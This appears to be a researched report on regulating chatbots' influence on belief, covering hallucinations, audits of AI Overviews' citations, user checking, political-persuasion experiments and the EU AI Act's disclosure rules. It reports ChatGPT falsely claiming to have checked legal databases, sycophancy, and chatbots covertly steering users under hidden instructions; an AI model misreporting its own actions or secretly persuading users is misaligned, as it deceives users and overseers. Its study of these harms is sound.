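# Whether and how to regulate the influence of chatbots on what people believe

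## How a chatbot's answer becomes a user's belief

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. People use ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and similar services to look up facts, draft letters, make sense of a diagnosis or settle an argument. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, meaning that it develops the chatbot and offers it under its own name. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for that company alone.

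Consulting a chatbot may give someone a new belief, make them more confident in an old one, or make them less inclined to check. Together, these effects are called epistemic influence ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief). People disagree about whether governments should regulate it, because some chatbot answers are false and users often cannot tell which. The proposed guardrails are legal duties or limits on chatbot providers, as distinct from the software filters that engineers also call guardrails.

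### How a model produces an answer

Chatbots of this kind run on a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe how such a model is trained in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. The model receives a passage from a huge collection of text, predicts the next word, and adjusts its numbers according to how far its prediction was from the actual next word. Developers repeat this until the predictions are good enough, then use human ratings to adjust the quality and tone of the output. When a user types a question, the model treats it as the start of a text and continues it piece by piece, choosing each piece based on everything before it. Many chatbots can also search the web, and most follow written instructions from the provider that the user never sees.

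The prediction step does not check whether a sentence is true, so a chatbot produces false sentences in the same way as true ones, and they read just as well. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a chatbot presents as fact. In March 2023, ChatGPT told one of the philosophers that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa in 1815, almost three centuries after his death; by July it was giving the date as 1502. It also cited a nonexistent article in *Philosophical Psychology*, complete with volume and page numbers. Newer models make fewer such mistakes but still make some, partly because common training methods reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

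Usually no one can explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer. Heersmink and colleagues identify two causes. Providers do not publish exactly which texts they trained on, so outsiders cannot trace a claim to its origin. And even someone who had the full list and could inspect every number in the model could not explain why one prompt led to one particular sentence. Developers can explain only somewhat more than users, because they know what instructions they gave the chatbot. Research on interpreting the insides of models may make answers easier to explain.

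### From the company to the user

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take a common painkiller with his blood pressure tablets. There are five steps between the chatbot company's decisions and what he takes, and each type of guardrail acts mainly at one of them.

| Step | What happens | Guardrail that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The provider chooses the training, the hidden instructions and the chatbot's manner | Limits on persuasive design: features that make a chatbot more convincing or harder to leave |
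| Answer | The model produces a statement, or abstains by declining or saying that it does not know | Accuracy standard: a rule on how often, or with what care, factual statements must be right |
| Presentation | The answer reaches the screen with a certain tone, label and context | Identity disclosure (this is an AI system) and purpose disclosure (what its instructions aim to achieve, including any aim to persuade) |
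| Checking | The user compares the answer with other sources, or does not | Reliability warning: a notice that answers may be wrong and need checking |
| Belief or action | The user accepts the answer or acts on it | Liability: the provider pays for resulting harm |

Persuasive design includes flattery, simulated emotion and instructions to persuade. One form, sycophancy, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. People worry most about these features in companion chatbots, which providers build to sustain a personal relationship over many conversations.

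The steps overlap more in practice than they do in the table. Liability applies last, after someone has acted on an answer and been harmed, but its main purpose is to change how the provider designs the chatbot. Proposals also tend to cover several steps. Cardiff University's *Philosophical Foundations for Chatbot Regulation* (2024), for example, recommends an opening statement that the speaker is not human, free access to human support, and liability for what the system produces.

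Research on overreliance, the acceptance of wrong answers, supports looking at the whole path from a chatbot's answer to a user's belief. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of overreliance into traits of the model (such as sycophancy), features of the surrounding system (such as whether it shows uncertainty) and limits of the user (such as time and expertise). According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), users' confidence in an answer depends mainly on its language, density and style, and they trust fluent, extensive text even when its facts are imprecise.

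Whether users check a chatbot's answers is harder to observe. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. When the answer contained something checkable, users questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. In the other 71.3% of cases, users may have checked the answer elsewhere, which the records would not show. But the answers gave users little help with checking. While 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, only 1.33% contained a written web address. The true gap could be smaller, because some links that users saw on screen may be missing from the saved records.

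### Why the usual tests of a source fail

Opacity alone would not be a reason for alarm. A patient cannot retrace a cardiologist's reasoning either, and Heersmink and colleagues accept that human thought can be opaque too. Laypeople judge experts by indirect tests, which Heersmink and colleagues take from the philosopher Alvin Goldman: how well the expert argues, whether other experts agree, how those experts rate this one, the expert's track record, and any interests or biases. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, discusses a similar list of methods that people use to assess claims they meet online. Both papers conclude that the tests work badly for chatbots.

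One reason to trust a source is its track record. If it is right about what a user already knows, it is probably right about neighbouring matters, because it would be a coincidence if its knowledge ended exactly where the user's does. Magnus tested this on ChatGPT in 2023 with the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science. ChatGPT could explain inductive risk, a well-known related topic, but still got the thesis itself completely wrong. Exam results are another kind of track record. Heersmink and colleagues note that GPT-4 outscored most human candidates in law and medicine, but caution that reliability may drop in subjects that the training data cover thinly, and that users cannot see which subjects those are.

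The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* observes that reputation disciplines speakers because they put some of it at stake with each assertion. A chatbot's provider also has a reputation to lose, but it attaches to the product as a whole, and the product keeps changing. Magnus points out that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, its engineers may have improved it generally or may have patched only that mistake. A third party cannot easily vouch for a chatbot either. Specialists can confirm that a thermometer works, but Heersmink and colleagues find no expert able to take general responsibility for a chatbot's answers. Asking the chatbot to vouch for itself is even less reliable. In 2023 a US judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal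 databases, to which it had no access.

A chatbot's style misleads users for a different reason. People who can write like a physicist have usually learned some physics, so their fluency is decent evidence of knowledge. A program trained to resemble existing text can write the same way without that knowledge.

A user can still reject a chatbot's answer for being implausible. In one exchange, ChatGPT attributed the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the thesis's name is enough to show is wrong. But according to Magnus, an answer's plausibility gives little extra reason to believe it, because a chatbot states guesses and settled facts in the same tone.

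The remaining check is to compare sources, which seems more useful than Magnus suggests. Magnus argues that a second chatbot adds almost nothing, and that a reader who consults traditional sources anyway doesn't need the first one. But confirming an answer is often faster than finding it, and a chatbot that links to its sources can speed up both. Heersmink and colleagues count cross-checking among the responsible ways to use an opaque tool. When an answer comes without sources, the user faces what *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes as a "source barrier", and has to trust the model or start again elsewhere.

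Magnus also makes a stronger claim, that a chatbot has a model of discourse but not of the world, and so cannot be an authority at all. This is open to dispute. He himself reports an experiment in which a model trained only on records of the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board, though he doubts that the result carries over to chatbots. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, adopt the respectable philosophical view that a system can yield justified beliefs without understanding anything, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, replies that reliability is not enough, since a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly jams on every jump is not one to trust. Regulators need not settle this dispute. It is more useful for them to know that a high average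 score is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct.

### Trust, reliance and expected harm

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer or acting on it. People often show one without the other. A hurried user may copy out an answer that she half doubts, and another may admire a chatbot and still look everything up. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that underreliance, the rejection of right answers, can do as much damage as overreliance, the acceptance of wrong ones. Because reliance can fail in either direction, researchers have argued against treating maximum trust as the goal, as *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports. Minimum trust would be no better a goal, since a warning that makes people doubt every answer equally does not help them tell right answers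 from wrong ones.

A rough formula helps in comparing guardrails:

expected harm = users × share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers relied on × loss per case

Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people each ask a chatbot one question about their medicines and 4% of the answers are wrong. If users rely on half of those 40,000 wrong answers, 20,000 people act on an error, and at an average loss of $30 each the harm comes to $600,000. An accuracy standard aims to lower the error rate, and a warning aims to lower the share of wrong answers that users rely on. The two rates may be linked. If the error rate fell to 2%, but users then checked less and relied on 80% of the wrong answers, the harm would be $480,000. That is a drop of a fifth, compared with a half if reliance had stayed the same.

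*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) estimated the two middle factors for confidently worded answers. In English, 11.26% of GPT-4o's confident answers to multiple-choice exam questions were wrong, and participants chose to rely on 66.34% of confident answers. The product of the two rates is about 7.5%, compared with 11.7% for Japanese. The model dates from 2024, so the error rates are out of date. The calculation also has to assume that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, because participants saw only the opening words of each reply to a geography question.

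An average of $30 does not show whether the harm comes from thousands of wasted trips to the pharmacy or a handful of grave injuries. The formula also leaves out the benefit of correct answers and what people would have consulted instead. A chatbot that makes many errors may still reduce harm overall if it makes fewer than the website people would otherwise have read.

### Grounds for regulating, and the presumption against

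Arguments for guardrails rest on three grounds. One is that users cannot judge the quality of an answer before they rely on it. Users who do not already know the subject can cross-check an answer, as Heersmink and colleagues recommend, so the same paper's claim that they find it impossible to detect a hallucination is too strong if taken literally. However, checking takes time, and most people asked the chatbot to save time. The man with the painkiller could phone a pharmacist, but nothing on his screen indicates that he should check this answer.

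Errors also reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. If a doctor relies on a wrong answer, the patient bears the consequences, and if a lawyer does, the client and the court bear them. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a slower effect on shared knowledge, citing randomised experiments in which writers with a model's help produced less varied ideas and kept converging on similar phrasing after the help stopped. Marchal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, warn of "epistemic drift" if poorly aligned systems come to produce and curate much of what people read. That is largely a forecast about more autonomous systems, whereas the harm to patients and clients can already happen.

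The remaining ground concerns wrongs more than losses. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) proposes thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose objectives are set by the company that deploys it. The paper asserts, without measuring it, that those objectives are rarely aligned with users' well-being. However common the practice is, a person whom a company secretly steers has a complaint even if the resulting belief is true and causes no loss, because the company has used that person's judgment for its own ends. Steering doesn't require false statements either. In an example from Pritchard, a car salesman says nothing untrue but leaves a customer's mistake uncorrected. In his account, a person can betray trust while a device can only disappoint, which suggests that the wrong lies with the company that wrote the chatbot's instructions.

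The presumption that adults may choose their own sources weighs against regulation. People consult horoscopes, partisan newspapers and opinionated relatives, and free societies do not require those sources to prove their accuracy first. On this view, whoever wants a rule must justify it, and a user's bad choice of adviser is not by itself a reason for the state to intervene. The presumption is strongest against rules that would withhold an answer from an informed adult who wants it and who alone will bear the consequences. It has little force against disclosure rules, since a person cannot choose a source without knowing what it is or whom it serves, and it does not cover harm to patients and clients who did not choose the source.

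## How often chatbots mislead people and how far they change minds

Anyone who proposes a guardrail has to show that chatbots mislead people often enough, or change their minds far enough, to justify it. The newest evidence on error comes mostly from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes and Google places above its search results. More than two billion people see these summaries, and most of the summaries link to the web pages they draw on, so outsiders can compare them with their sources. AI Overviews are not quite chatbots, because they appear whether or not the user wanted them, but the same kind of model writes both.

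### Wrong answers and unsupported citations

The best-known figure is that Google's AI Overviews are right about nine times in ten. It comes from a study that Oumi, a company that offers tools for building AI models, did for the *New York Times*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the figure along with Google's reply that the study had "serious holes". *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi ran Google searches on questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers, and saved each overview and the passages it cited. An AI model checked whether the overview contained the right answer, and Oumi's own detector checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

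Of the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess in early 2026, 91% contained the right answer. Only 39% were right and fully supported by their sources, and another 52% were right but included at least one claim that the cited passages did not support. The 39% calls for more caution than the 91%, because an unsupported claim may still be true, Oumi checked its detector by hand on only 25 accurate overviews, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that people need such detectors.

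Press coverage overstated these results. The Decoder calculated that a 9% error rate means millions of wrong answers an hour at Google's scale, but that would be true only if ordinary searches were as hard as SimpleQA's questions. A Google spokesperson said they are not as hard, and that some of SimpleQA's own answers are wrong. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% on a corrected version of the set, which addresses the faulty answers but not the objection that SimpleQA's questions are harder than ordinary searches.

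According to Webb, the share of all overviews compared that were correct but could not be verified through their links rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. By that account, the unverifiable share of correct overviews rose from about 42% to 60%. The Decoder reported the 37% and 56% figures as shares of correct answers only. The comparison covered 158 questions, and the share answered correctly rose from 89% to 94%.

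Two university audits used questions closer to what people type. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of the unsupported claims did not appear in the cited pages at all, but for 4.1% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed with one another. The researchers' software did not read social media posts. If those posts supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

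Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that uses realistic health conversations. After correcting for their detector's mistakes, they estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements in the overviews, 20.8% asserted a fact without citing any page. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

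| Audit | When | Questions | Share of claims that the cited pages supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Early 2026 | Hard factual questions with known answers | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending searches on all subjects | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Realistic health questions | 57% of those with a citation |

The gap between 89% and 57% is probably due in part to the kind of question. Trending searches are mostly a few words long, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described one person's circumstances. The method of counting matters too, since a sentence with three facts is harder to support in full than each fact alone. The subject matter does not explain the gap, because health was the best-supported category in the audit by Xu and colleagues, at 94.8%, although that figure is based on only 74 health overviews.

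Agnoli and colleagues measured whether claims were true separately from whether a page supported them, using the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Much of the loss came from omissions, as they scored 21.6% on completeness and 54.2% on accuracy. More worryingly, when physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, the overview contained such a claim in 22.2% of cases. An AI model did the grading, but on a sample of earlier examples it agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another.

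Well-supported overviews were no more accurate than poorly supported ones, which is evidence against treating citations as a sign of accuracy. Overviews also lacked citations more often when a mistake could do more harm, with 17.6% citing nothing on questions the researchers classed as high-risk, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

Recent figures for chatbots themselves are more scattered. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports another test, in which major models failed 57% of the financial questions. These percentages depend heavily on how hard the questions were and what counted as failure, so neither shows how often chatbots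 are wrong in everyday use. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some repeated the falsehoods even after Full Fact had published corrections, so putting accurate information on the web is not enough by itself to stop chatbots repeating false claims.

There are signs that chatbots are improving. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of models with web access, which found that sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the statements, far worse than any result in the table. The comparison is loose because the systems and questions were different. The audits do not provide a single error rate that a regulator could use in a cost estimate or an accuracy standard. A product can be right about most of what people look up and still give bad advice on a long question about a sick child.

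### Whether users check

An error does harm only if someone relies on it. In the real conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned 28.7% of checkable answers, either by checking them (asking for a source, or whether the chatbot was sure) or by challenging them (saying the answer was wrong or offering a correction). Both were concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five checkable answers, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 71% or more of those answers. Conversations seeking technical help or information were over twice as likely to be in that tenth as conversations seeking help with writing.

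The wording of an answer made little difference to how users reacted. They were slightly more likely to ask for evidence when a chatbot expressed uncertainty, but the task they had come with predicted their reaction better than any feature of the reply. Users asked more questions after answers that contained a web address. Perhaps a link gives people something to argue with, or perhaps chatbots supply links mainly on disputed subjects. Records of this kind are not enough to distinguish between those explanations.

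The overall rate of questioning, 28.7%, misses any checking that users did elsewhere. It also leaves out anyone who read the answer and left, because the analysis classified users by their next message. Leaving may be the most common response to the answer to a quick factual question. Nobody established whether the answers were right, so a user who disputes a correct answer counts the same as one who catches a mistake. The rate therefore doesn't directly measure whether users relied on the answers appropriately.

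The sample is biased because it includes only users who chose to publish their conversations or agreed to have them recorded. The latest conversations are from October 2025. An AI model labelled the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it had marked as checking or challenging, but did not measure how many such replies the model had missed.

Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Some users didn't need to click because they had already found what they wanted, but fewer people saw a page that might have contradicted the summary.

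Hallucinations do not always reduce people's trust in chatbots. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. About two thirds of those who used chatbots had noticed a hallucination. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one. Several lost trust during the survey itself, after seeing an example. One of them had been using ChatGPT to summarise texts and wondered whether to stop.

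Unchanged trust is not necessarily a bad sign, because some participants said they had been sceptical from the start. About one in ten described adjusting their trust to the stakes, for example by relying on a chatbot for shopping but not for important questions in fields they did not know. That is close to what appropriate reliance requires. However, Ryser and colleagues relied on people's descriptions of their own attitudes and recruited participants through a university, LinkedIn and e-mail. They consider the sample representative of people from similar backgrounds, but people who answer eleven open-ended questions about hallucinations are likely to be more alert to them than most.

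The share of wrong answers that people rely on, which is the middle term in the harm formula, therefore remains uncertain outside the laboratory. There is good evidence that many users do not visibly check answers, but much less evidence about what they do when an answer is wrong and matters to them.

### Chatbots that set out to persuade

Chatbots mislead people by accident when they make errors, but a provider could also use one to change minds on purpose. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite the episode as an example of what people fear, but note that a company could be far more subtle.

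In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, then rated their agreement again. They had to exchange at least two rounds of messages and could exchange up to ten. Most went well beyond the minimum, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

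Across versions of the test, opinion moved by an average of 9.4 points. Conversation moved opinion 41% more than a written message in one comparison and 52% more in another. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial shift.

Two changes that many people fear would make chatbots more persuasive had little effect. Giving the model information about the user, so that it could tailor its arguments, added less than half a point. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in training computation added only about 1.6 points. Larger gains came from choices that a provider makes after the main training. In one method, a second model scored at least a dozen possible replies at every turn and picked the one most likely to change the user's mind. With this method, an open model with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, became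 at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Rules that bind only the largest providers would not cover a system like this.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence also worked well, adding 2.3 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions they tested. They had an AI model rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after confirming on a subset that its ratings closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but that share tended to fall as persuasion rose.

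| Change to the chatbot | Gain in persuasion | Change in the share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the most persuasive of many possible replies (open models) | 2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points on average | From 78% to 62% for GPT-4o of March 2025 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |

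The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, and 29.7% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations persuasive, since instructing one model to make things up produced more falsehoods but did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. If so, an accuracy standard would make persuasive chatbots more truthful without making them much less persuasive.

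Later models are at least as persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. They also showed some participants a real campaign advertisement for comparison. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition, the advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved people by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. Because a technical fault left the minimum-wage video blank, the 5.9 figure comes from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

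The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because the advertisements ran for 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation took seven turns and contained more than 600 words from the chatbot. Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how much of either effect lasted.

Among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive at 18.7 points and Grok 4 the least at 11.8, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. The instruction to use facts, which had worked so well for Hackenburg and colleagues, gave no overall advantage. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Banning one persuasive technique based on the 2025 results might therefore make little difference to the next generation of models, or even make some of them more persuasive.

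### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in both sets of experiments were paid to discuss a political topic with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how often people would choose to sit through such a conversation. Velez and colleagues set out to learn what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it also tries to persuade them.

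Researchers built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and image features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had grown used to the product, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued with 1,422 of them about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. It argued against the policy with people who had favoured it beforehand and for the policy with people who had opposed it. Its hidden instructions told it to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. The other participants used the same assistant without those instructions. At the end, 632 of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued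 openly against their view, as in the survey experiments.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One open conversation moved it about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. If the final survey had been a ballot on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have changed the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

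This is partly because the subject seldom came up, even though the team had chosen basic income because it fits so many everyday conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered an argument about it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which nearly doubled the proportion, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. Questions about the economy made up 1.8% of conversations on the platform, while abortion accounted for 0.04%.

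Rarity cannot be the whole story, though, as a short calculation shows:

average effect on everyone = share reached × average effect on those reached

Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assistant argue its assigned side. If those people had moved as far as the ones who had an open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). The actual effect was 0.034, which implies an effect of only 0.068 on each person reached. Missing the message therefore cut the average effect roughly in half, and the message moved people who heard it only about a fifth as far as an open conversation did.

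The covert argument was shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants in the open conversation also gave their opinions as soon as it ended, whereas someone in the covert group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues looked at people whose conversations gave an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey and found an effect of 0.14 on those the argument reached. The effect fading over time therefore seems to explain some of the difference, although the researchers warn against reading that comparison as cause and effect.

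The covert group also rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues regard this as a commercial deterrent, since a company that steers its users may lose them, but the deterrent looks weak in their own data. The differences were about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, and the covert group's trust in the assistant and actual use of it did not measurably fall. The consent form had also warned participants that they might see persuasive material, a warning that ordinary users of a commercial product would not get.

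These results weaken the claim that a provider could quietly swing public opinion by adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. They do not apply to several other ways of influencing people.

The study did not test slanted answers to questions that users had asked. The covert assistant inserted a remark about basic income into conversations about something else, but did not shade its answer to someone who wanted to know whether basic income works. The researchers also did not test biased sources or a model trained to persuade. A side experiment on the same platform suggests that slanted answers might have a larger effect. Before the main study began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three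 weeks later. That is several times the effect of the covert campaign, and it came from discussing a single assigned topic.

How often users would see slanted answers depends on what they ask. In September 2026, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and 5.75% were about politics, public policy and social issues more broadly, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. People may be more likely to see slanted answers in Google's AI Overviews, because these appear even when someone only meant to search. Xu and colleagues collected trending searches and found that nearly 65% of those phrased as questions produced an AI Overview. They also cite an experiment in which AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and support for policies.

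Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections, where people have firmer views, and earlier research on campaigns supports this. But much of what people ask a chatbot is not political. Someone choosing a mortgage or a medicine may have no prior opinion, and the chatbot's provider may have more to gain from steering that choice than from changing a view on basic income. None of these persuasion experiments covers such commercial steering.

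Eight weeks is also short compared with years of daily use. But the weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up, and participants who had more of the persuasive conversations moved no further than those who had fewer, which is some evidence against slow accumulation. The team had planned another survey four weeks later to see how much of the effect lasted, but dropped it because the initial effect was so small.

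A small effect can matter when it reaches enough people. If a provider steered ten million voters and shifted their votes by the estimated one percentage point, that would move 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But the estimate is too imprecise to justify or dismiss this concern. Its margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one, so the true result could be anything from a loss of 160,000 votes to a gain of 370,000. By the usual rules of thumb, an experiment would need about 37,000 participants to detect a one-point shift reliably, and this one had 2,566 in its final comparison.

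## Telling users that they are talking to an AI, and what it is trying to do

Disclosure is the mildest of the proposed guardrails because it leaves a chatbot free to give any answer and only adds a fact about where the answer comes from. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and several US states have identity notices of their own. Article 50(1) does not require anyone to disclose what they have instructed a chatbot to achieve. An experiment published eleven days after the rule took effect suggests that disclosing this goal would be more useful than disclosing that the chatbot is an AI.

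### What Article 50 requires

The duty falls on providers. Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A company in San Francisco has the same duty as a Lisbon town hall that builds a chatbot for its own website. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, a company also becomes a provider if it modifies someone else's system and puts it into service under its own name. Open-source systems are not exempt, but systems that serve only scientific research are. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

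The notice must reach each person by their first interaction with the system and stand out from whatever else is on the screen. A chatbot must therefore show it at least once at the start of a session.

A provider can leave the notice out if the law authorises the system for detecting or prosecuting crime, or if it is obvious that the system is an AI. The test of obviousness, which comes from consumer law, is whether a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would realise what they were dealing with. The European Commission limits the second exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding tool sold only to professional developers qualifies, and so does a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. A help-desk chatbot does not, because people can know that chatbots exist and still not recognise one. A provider also cannot rely on the exception if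 children, elderly people or others who might be confused can use the system. On that reading, ChatGPT and its competitors must carry the notice, even though most of their users surely know they are talking to an AI.

A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. The EU's AI Office enforces the rule for chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model, including the best-known ones, and national product-safety authorities enforce it for the rest. Anyone affected can lodge a complaint.

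### What counts as telling someone

The notice has the ambitious aim of helping people make informed decisions about what the system produces, avoid overreliance and trust the system about as much as it deserves. This aim is close to appropriate reliance.

Providers may choose their own form of disclosure, but the European Commission regards several as insufficient on their own. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough because users often do not read them, nor is an invisible watermark, because only software can detect it. The word "assistant" is too vague, since assistants can be human, and "Services on this website use AI" does not make clear which replies come from a machine. "This system uses LLMs" names a technology without explaining that no person is answering. On a phone line, a distinctive tone can accompany a spoken statement but cannot replace it.

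One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, because the Commission wants to avoid "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often. It still expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as companion chatbots, conversations with children or people in distress, and financial, legal or health advice. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it. The man with the painkiller would probably get a periodic reminder, but he already knows he is talking to an AI, and the reminder would not help him judge whether the answer is right.

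The European Commission's guidelines say that an AI agent, which can book, buy or negotiate for someone, should disclose that it is artificial and also name the person it is acting for. The Commission's reason is that people should be able to tell who delegated the task and who is accountable for the consequences. A chatbot that argues for a political campaign raises the same concern, because disclosing that it is an AI does not tell voters whom it represents.

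### What happened when researchers tested the label

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether an identity label makes a chatbot less persuasive. The experiment took place in the last week before Article 50 applied, with 1,500 British adults recruited through an online panel. Each participant rated one of 60 policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with the most effective fact-based instructions from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Those instructions told it to lead with evidence and hide its aim. Only the notice differed between groups.

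| Participants | What they saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| 509 | No notice | 12.6 points |
| 494 | A label saying that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| 497 | The same label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

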